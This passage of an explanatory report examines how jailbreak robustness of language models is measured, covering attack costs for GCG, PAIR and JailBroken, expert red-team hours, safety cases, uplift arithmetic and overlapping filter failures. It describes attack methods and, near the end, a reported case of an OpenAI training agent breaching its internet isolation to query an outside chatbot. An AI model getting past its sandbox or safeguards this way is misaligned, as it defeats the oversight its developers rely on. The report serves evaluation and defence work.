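They summarise each curve by the compute at which risk first reaches 50%. The next table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, for the open-weight model Qwen3-4B and for a version with extra safety training. The attacks are GCG, the search for strings of odd characters; PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal; and JailBroken, which picks from eight ready-made ways to disguise the prompt.

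| Attack | Qwen3-4B: compute to 50% risk | Success within ten steps | Safety-trained version: compute to 50% risk | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | never reached | 36% | 189 | 67% |
| PAIR | 31 | 98% | 45 | 75% |
| JailBroken | 21 | 86% | 25 | 83% |

The extra training raised the cost of PAIR by 43% but made GCG more effective. With or without that training, an attacker free to choose would use the ready-made disguises, whose cost rose by only about 16%. A developer who reported only the PAIR result would overstate the improvement.

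Like an average success rate, the average compute needed for an attack can hide weak areas. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. Safety training raised the compute needed overall, but some categories still took much less than others.

Operations are an imperfect measure of resistance, because a larger model uses more of them to answer any question. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion version. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so most of that difference would appear even if the attack needed the same number of steps on both. Comparisons between models of the same size avoid this problem. The 50% threshold can also mislead. On one version of Tulu 3, another open model, PAIR succeeded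 on 42% of requests within ten steps, yet the compute to 50% risk is infinite because the risk never reached 50%.

### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures robustness by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the team broke the first in 10 minutes with a public attack. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The team attributes such gains to the money and effort developers put into safeguards, since it found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

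The "40 times" figure quoted from this comparison rests on one search per model. If every hour of work had the same chance of success, a break after seven hours would be compatible with an average search time anywhere from about 2 to about 280 hours. Two equally robust models would produce a 42-fold gap in favour of the newer one about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

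The improvement was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break. Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and notes that attackers also improve, with an hour of the team's work in 2025 achieving more than an hour two years earlier. So a later model that took the same seven hours to break might well have better safeguards.

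Counting hours of human work also leaves out the work done by software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team used its own algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts until the model gave step-by-step instructions for a lethal mixture. Someone without that software would probably take longer.

By the end of 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The published results from 2026 don't show a clear rise in the time required:

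- In the spring, the team needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, and that the institute couldn't verify the final fix.
- In July, OpenAI reported that the team had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.
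- For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. Its own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and it added defences against them. The system card's account of this red-teaming gives no figure for hours of expert work.

The seven-hour search concerned biology and the six-hour one cyber misuse, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline in robustness. For GPT-5.6, the institute could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time what the filters had flagged, which ordinary attackers cannot do. The four companies that tested GPT-6 Astra found no qualifying break, and OpenAI found that earlier jailbreaks no longer worked. Both results are encouraging, but without the hours each company spent, a reader can't tell how much more effort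 it would take to break GPT-6 Astra.

### One model, several costs

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, shows how much the cost of a successful attack depends on who carries it out. Three groups looked for universal jailbreaks in it within a few weeks of each other.

| Attacker | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | None found |
| OpenAI | More than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search | The best one completed 10% of a set of cyber tasks with safeguards on, and none after further fixes |
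| UK AISI | Experts who could see how the safeguards responded | Found in every round, often within hours |

The results are compatible because FAR.AI tested the model after its release, when OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses that the others reported, and used a weaker kind of attack. But a reader who saw only one row could conclude that a break takes more than $14,000, a huge amount of computing, or an afternoon, depending on the row. As with success rates, such a measure means little without a description of the attacker's tools, skill and access.

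Even figures in the same unit may not be comparable between models. OpenAI's partial count for GPT-6 Astra is about 200,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.6. The newer model's test was not necessarily weaker, because the count covers only some of the searches and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same computing power.

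### When someone shares or automates the attack

All these figures measure the time or money it takes to find a jailbreak, and using someone else's takes far less. If one person spends $14,000 on a search and posts the result online, a thousand others can use it for free, or pay an average of $14 each if they share the bill. In the ten-minute break in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, the specialists started with an attack that was already public. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find the building blocks for some of its successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine.

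Automation also makes it easier to find new jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone with such a tool needs less expert time for each new jailbreak, though they must still pay for many queries and avoid suspension. A developer's estimate that a jailbreak takes several hours or several thousand dollars can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

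A developer that runs its model on its own servers can raise the cost of an attack again by blocking a published one. If it takes a week to notice and block the attack, anyone who has seen it can use it cheaply during that week. A developer that reports the cost of first breaking its model should therefore also report how long repairs usually take. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

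### Attackers who can switch models

An attacker who wants help with a particular task can take it to any model that is able to do it. The relevant cost is then the lowest one available:

Cost of help with a task = the smallest Cⱼ among all models j that can do the task

Here Cⱼ is the cost of breaking model j. By FAR.AI's averages, $58 would be enough for a task that Grok 4.5 can do in one of its weak domains. Anthropic could double the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 without changing that figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the group's security depends largely on the weakest model an attacker can reach. Switching between models also adds risk for the attacker, since each failed attempt gives another company's security staff a chance to notice.

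Open-weight models lower the minimum cost of an attack further, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusal training and run it without filters. The attacker gives up some capability, but possibly not much. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

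Strong safeguards on a leading model still have value during that interval, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap to obtain. For cyber misuse, they might use the new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. A high cost of attack therefore protects mainly the abilities that cheaper models lack. A developer who cites that cost in a safety claim should identify those abilities and estimate how long the lead will last.

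## What a safety claim needs besides a number

People who choose or regulate AI systems often face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hospital should buy a chatbot or whether a government should allow a release. They don't have time to study every attack method, so a single robustness number is attractive. That number can be enough for some of these decisions, but accepting the remaining risk also requires an argument.

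### The case for single numbers

A number that everyone calculates the same way makes comparison easy. A buyer can read a ranking in a minute and may never open the system cards behind it. Rankings also give companies a reason to compete on safety, because a grade lower than a competitor's is harder to ignore than a criticism deep in a long report. In the Future of Life Institute's grades for summer 2026, which cover company practices as well as models, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Three companies received failing grades.

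Regulators benefit from a test that everyone agreed on beforehand. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, when Anthropic released Fable, government officials feared that people could get around its safeguards, and they improvised a response through informal channels. An agreed test would have given Anthropic and the government a common measure of how well the safeguards held, though it would not have settled the dispute over severity.

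Readers may also understand what a score represents better than they understand its limits. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents a public website that grades 18 models from F- to A+ using 19 benchmarks. Of the 21 people asked to try it, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the participants judged their own understanding, so the figures are only suggestive.

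The same website lets users grade models by their lowest score across several versions of each test item, instead of their average. The models' scores then fall by 14 to 37 points. Some fall is inevitable, because a minimum can't be higher than an average, but the ranking can change too, which a buyer who looked only at the average grade would miss.

### Failing a basic test and passing it

A single number is most useful as a minimum that every system has to meet. Suppose a basic test tries well-known attacks on 200 models, 100 with adequate safeguards and 100 without. 99 of the adequate models pass, but so do 60 of the inadequate ones, because the test doesn't cover their weaknesses.

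| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards | 99 | 1 |
| Inadequate safeguards | 60 | 40 |

Of the 41 models that fail, 40 have inadequate safeguards, so failing raises the probability of inadequate safeguards from 50% to 98%. Passing is weaker evidence, because only 99 of the 159 models that pass have adequate safeguards, which raises that probability from 50% to 62%. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which requires a model to withstand combinations of known techniques, relies on this difference.

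A harder test makes a pass more informative. If only five of the inadequate models passed and the adequate ones passed as often as before, a pass would raise the probability that a model is adequate to 95%. Even a failure can be uninformative if the test is bad, because a model may be marked as failing for answering questions about dating apps when nothing is wrong with it.

Whether a single number is enough therefore depends on the safety claim. A number may be enough to support the claim that one system is safer than another if both systems faced the same test and the gap between them is larger than the likely error. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of attack tested. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, for example, ranked twelfth against single-message attacks but first against attacks carried out over a conversation.

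A number is enough, by definition, to show that a system meets a threshold, but somebody still has to justify the threshold. This is easy for a rule that blocks the release of any model with a success rate above 5%, because it only screens out the worst models, and much harder for a rule that permits release below 2%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies justifying the threshold as the main gap in current practice, since evaluators need to know which measure to use and what value of it corresponds to a given level of risk.

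A claim that the remaining risk is acceptable needs estimates of attackers and harm as well as a robustness number. A yes-or-no decision doesn't require combining these into a single score. Driving examiners, for example, decide whether to grant a licence without averaging the eyesight test with the road test.

### How a safety case works

Other dangerous industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore energy companies and most British military aircraft programmes later adopted them. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes, requires a safety case to cover "a given application in a given environment". A developer therefore makes a safety case for a particular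 model release, set of users and set of safeguards, and has to revise it if any of these change.

A safety case is organized as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that a chatbot adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. The smaller claims below it would together establish the main claim, and the evidence below them supports the smaller claims. An attack success rate is evidence for one of the smaller claims.

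*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two forms of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker, so safeguards hardly matter. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep attackers from using them. Robustness evidence matters mainly for the second.

### A worked example for misuse safeguards

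*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, is the most detailed public example. It follows a hypothetical developer's reasoning from red-teaming to release.

In the example's threat model, the attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" is a whole project, which may include thousands of messages, in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The main claim is that the chatbot does not raise expected harm above a threshold T, which the developer could state in deaths or dollars per year. The developer also has to show that the chatbot could not raise expected harm above T in some other way, such as by helping experts.

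**Red-team effort.** Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and a judge scores each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled against the hours spent. Two red-teamers with the same average success rate can produce very different lines. A steady rise means each answer takes fresh work, while a line that stays flat for 30 hours and then shoots up means the red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak.

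Account bans would disrupt this test, because the red-teamers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. So the developer leaves the red-teamers' accounts open, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds the time it would take to replace it. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the developer's identity checks. The result is E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

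**Expected attempts and harm.** The developer next converts time into risk. Clymer and colleagues use an integral, but a sum shows the idea:

Risk = a × D × Σₜ f(t) × p(t)

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* is the share of attackers willing to spend time *t*, and *p(t)* is the chance that they succeed in that time. The developer calculates the uplift by subtracting the risk with no chatbot from the risk with the protected chatbot.

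Safeguards lower p(t) by wasting the attacker's time. If an attacker could make Q useful requests a day to an unprotected chatbot, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, getting equally far takes r/Q + E(r) days:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards add two days to every day of an attacker's useful work. An attacker willing to work for 90 days then gets only 30 days' worth of help.

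| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no chatbot | Success with unprotected chatbot | Success with protected chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 270 days | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.40% |

The 30-day attackers get ten useful days from the protected chatbot, and Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the expected damage is $28 million a year with no chatbot, $310 million with an unprotected one and $80 million with a protected one. The protected chatbot adds $52 million a year in expected damage, compared with $282 million for the unprotected one.

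A success rate such as Gray Swan's 1.4% affects this result only by changing how long the attacker takes. At a constant 1.4%, one answer takes about 71 tries. If each try takes 80 seconds, the ten answers the attacker needs each day take about 16 hours, or two working days, which is the delay in the example. But someone with a universal jailbreak needs only one try per answer, so the delay almost disappears and the attacker's chances return to those in the unprotected column.

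A safety claim also needs a plan for detecting new jailbreaks and responding to them. Clymer and colleagues expect universal jailbreaks to appear after release, so the developer in their example releases the chatbot only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, T. The developer then keeps paying people to look for new jailbreaks, including on black markets. If the estimate is heading above T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. To check that a month is fast enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. The simulated risk takes three months to cross T, because novices need a long time to turn the chatbot's answers into harm.

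That margin would disappear if an attacker could do great damage with a few answers in a few days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Their method is therefore better suited to assessing the risk from some kinds of weapon development than from a cyberattack that a single piece of code makes possible.

**Risk threshold.** If T were $60 million a year, the invented chatbot would pass with $52 million. The model can't show that $60 million is the right limit. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. British safety law also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a developer has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that could cheaply cut the $52 million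 to $30 million would therefore have to do so, even though $52 million is already below the threshold.

### When two filters fail on the same messages

Developers sometimes have a robustness number for each safeguard and want one for the whole system. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 5% of harmful exchanges. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same exchanges, both miss 5%. In general:

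Share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Separate tests of the two filters don't give the last term. It may be large, because the same disguise can defeat both. Suppose 5% of harmful exchanges use a cipher, and each filter misses 81% of these and 1% of the rest. That makes about 5% overall for each filter. Even if the errors are otherwise independent, the share that both miss is:

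0.05 × 0.81² + 0.95 × 0.01² ≈ 3.3%

This is 13 times the 0.25% a developer would get by multiplying the two headline rates. An attacker who always used the cipher would get past both filters 66% of the time.

Filters are especially likely to share weaknesses if a developer trained them on the same examples or built them from the same model. To check for shared weaknesses, testers can record every layer's verdict on every exchange, including those an earlier layer would have blocked. They can also switch off one layer at a time, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists many kinds of safeguard but makes no claim about which combination is best, on the grounds that researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

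### Bans and repairs

Some safeguards, such as account bans, work over days or weeks, so a one-time test will not capture them. If each try has a constant 1.4% chance of success, an attacker has a 25% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. If the company closes each account after 20 tries, the attacker needs ten accounts to raise that chance to 94%. The protection from bans therefore depends on how hard it is to open ten accounts, which tests of the model's replies cannot measure.

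Companies can also look for patterns across accounts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, describes how, after a release, AI agents and staff at the company search for users involved in cyber or biological misuse. They can combine information from several accounts, so they may catch someone who spreads suspicious requests over ten accounts.

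Rapid patching also reduces risk in a way that a one-off test doesn't measure. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example uses newly discovered jailbreaks to update its model and filters every 24 hours. A benchmark run on Monday would fully count a jailbreak that may no longer work on Tuesday, and would miss any that attackers discover on Wednesday.

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave report that most developers offer outsiders no official way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A promise to fix jailbreaks within a month is weak evidence for a safety case if the developer might not read reports of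 them.

Stopping a problem can also take much longer than detecting it. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the job after two and a half hours. No attacker was involved in this training accident, but the same delays matter for misuse. A developer that reports only its detection time may leave out the longest part of the response.

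### What evaluators recommend

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in five steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow in their example:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and name the attackers and the assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control the system's replies, those that control who gets access, and those that keep the other two working over time.
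3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect it or check it.
4. Plan when to test again, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, write down why, and share the reasons with outsiders who can criticise them.

A robustness number belongs in step 3. Someone who publishes only that number leaves out what the safeguards were for and why the result was good enough.

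GovAI goes into more detail for one domain. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from 2026, starts from the complaint that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. Its seven recommendations ask developers to:

1. report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests
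2. report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do
3. judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since business customers may get weaker filters than the public
4. specify how the safeguards must become stronger as the model becomes more helpful for biology
5. report how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings
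6. give vetted researchers special access, so that strict safeguards don't block legitimate science
7. add other forms of oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions for those researchers

The third recommendation would change the headline figure most, because a single success rate is usually measured against one set of filters. The second would make reporting the jailbreak tax routine.

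GovAI doesn't present the list as complete. It says that current evaluations largely concern the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the safeguards. Such a level would still be a single grade, with the same weighting problem as other composite scores. But it would draw on evidence about bans and monitoring, which an attack success rate leaves out.

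### What laws and companies now require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce those risks. The accompanying Code of Practice, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, prioritizes four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law describes the risks only loosely and doesn't specify which technical evaluations count as good evidence. A provider that cites a low attack success rate to show that it has met its duties therefore also has to explain why its tests were the right ones.

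Companies' own safety frameworks partly fill this gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria and observed that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it examined include conditions for halting development or release if safeguards are insufficient. In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the EU Code and California's frontier AI law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the models that the company has released and, for some risks, those it uses only internally.

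OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any further large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company says these documents would ideally be full safety cases, but it calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines mainly concern what a model might do by itself during training, so they are not a safety case against misuse.

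In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to cover training through public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold the model back. Before releasing its most advanced models, it also repeats its automated attacks and publishes the results in a system card. It brings in outside testers for the most capable of these models. This process resembles the UK AISI's five steps, but readers of a system card still need the argument that connects the test results to the decision.

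Reporting of the numbers has improved in places. Anthropic, for example, broke down its prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 by environment and number of attempts. For chemical misuse, however, no one has yet published a figure for GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 attempts to compare with the 1.4%. Researchers have a standard called STREAM for reporting what models know about chemistry and biology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it to compare reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* GovAI's recommendations would provide a similar standard for reporting on safeguards.

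### Judgement and self-interest

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise, in which a company writes down reasons for what it had already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could do the same. They relate this concern to a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

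Their own criticism is that much of the writing on AI safety cases starts with a finished model and argues that tests have found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the test flights are only one part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues' example includes plenty of work after release, but it takes a dangerous model as given. A developer could follow the example exactly without having to explain why it left dangerous material in the training text.

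The example also shows how much a neatly structured argument can depend on judgement. It relies on "expert assessment" alone to show that the harmful requests are representative and that the assumptions and figures in the uplift calculation are cautious. In the invented calculation above, 20 attempts a year caused $52 million of added damage, and the chatbot passed. With 30 attempts and everything else the same, the added damage would be $78 million and the chatbot would fail. Nobody can count the people who will try to make a weapon next year, so the result depends on whether an expert guesses 20 or 30. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that choosing cautious values throughout could produce so many false alarms that developers stop listening.

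So the dollar figure at the end of a safety case is not very reliable as a measurement. But a developer that publishes 1.4% and releases its model has also guessed the number of attackers, without writing the guess down. The safety case states the guess, so an outsider can object that 20 is too low and recalculate. This is an advantage over the bare number only if outsiders see enough detail to redo the calculation and someone other than the author can reject the case.

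Developers have reasons to prefer a favourable conclusion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to boast of surviving outside tests and would be embarrassed to admit to a universal jailbreak. They also describe bug-bounty contracts that forbid researchers to disclose even jailbreaks that the company has fixed. Researchers may therefore have evidence against a safety case that they are not free to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a public standard and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. Readers could use these figures to check a developer's claim that it responds within a month.

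Some companies are starting to allow outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI also supports two Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Assessors inside the company can see evidence that no outside tester could collect. But OpenAI chooses to admit them, so their access is less secure than that of an inspector with a legal right to enter.

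### A one-page report

The template below puts the main evidence and the decision on one page. Orrery 3 is an invented chatbot whose developer used the uplift calculation from the worked example. The last rows list the person or body that accepted the risk (the "risk owner" in safety engineering) and what would reopen the decision.

| Item | Orrery 3: misuse for chemical weapons |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the safeguards below, the system adds less than $60 million a year in expected damage |
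| Attackers | Novices with less than $30,000 who see only the replies. The claim does not cover trained chemists |
| Version tested | Build of 3 November, with all production safeguards on |
| Fixed test | 400 private requests, 100 attempts each, using attacks from earlier contests |
| Success rate | 1.4% at one attempt (95% interval 1.1% to 1.7%), 10% at ten, 35% at 100 |
| Worst category | Obtaining materials: 4.1% at one attempt, 58% at 100 |
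| Judge | Caught 90 of 100 known harmful replies. Chemists confirmed every break that the rates include. Allowing for misses, the one-attempt rate is about 1.6% |
| Severity | Of 560 breaks, 490 added nothing to a search engine or the best open-weight model, 66 added a little and 4 added serious help |
| Adaptive test | Eight outside specialists worked 400 hours in total and knew which filters were running. They found one universal jailbreak after 31 hours. After the repair, 25 attacks that the developer had never seen all failed |
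| Layers | Each filter alone missed 5% of attacks, both together missed 3.3%, and the whole system missed 1.4% |
| Evasion time | Two days of extra work for each day's answers, including time lost to bans |
| Repairs | Typical time from report to fix: 3 days. Longest: 16 days |
| Added damage, public release | $52 million a year with 20 attempts. With 10 to 50 attempts, $26 million to $130 million |
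| Added damage, vetted business customers only | $13 million a year with 5 attempts |
| Who checked | An outside laboratory chose the requests and published its own summary. The developer paid for the work |
| Decision | The board's safety committee approved release to vetted customers and refused public release, because the upper estimate exceeds the limit |
| What reopens the decision | A new model or filter, a universal jailbreak that stays open for 30 days, or evidence of more than 23 attempts a year, the point at which added damage reaches $60 million |
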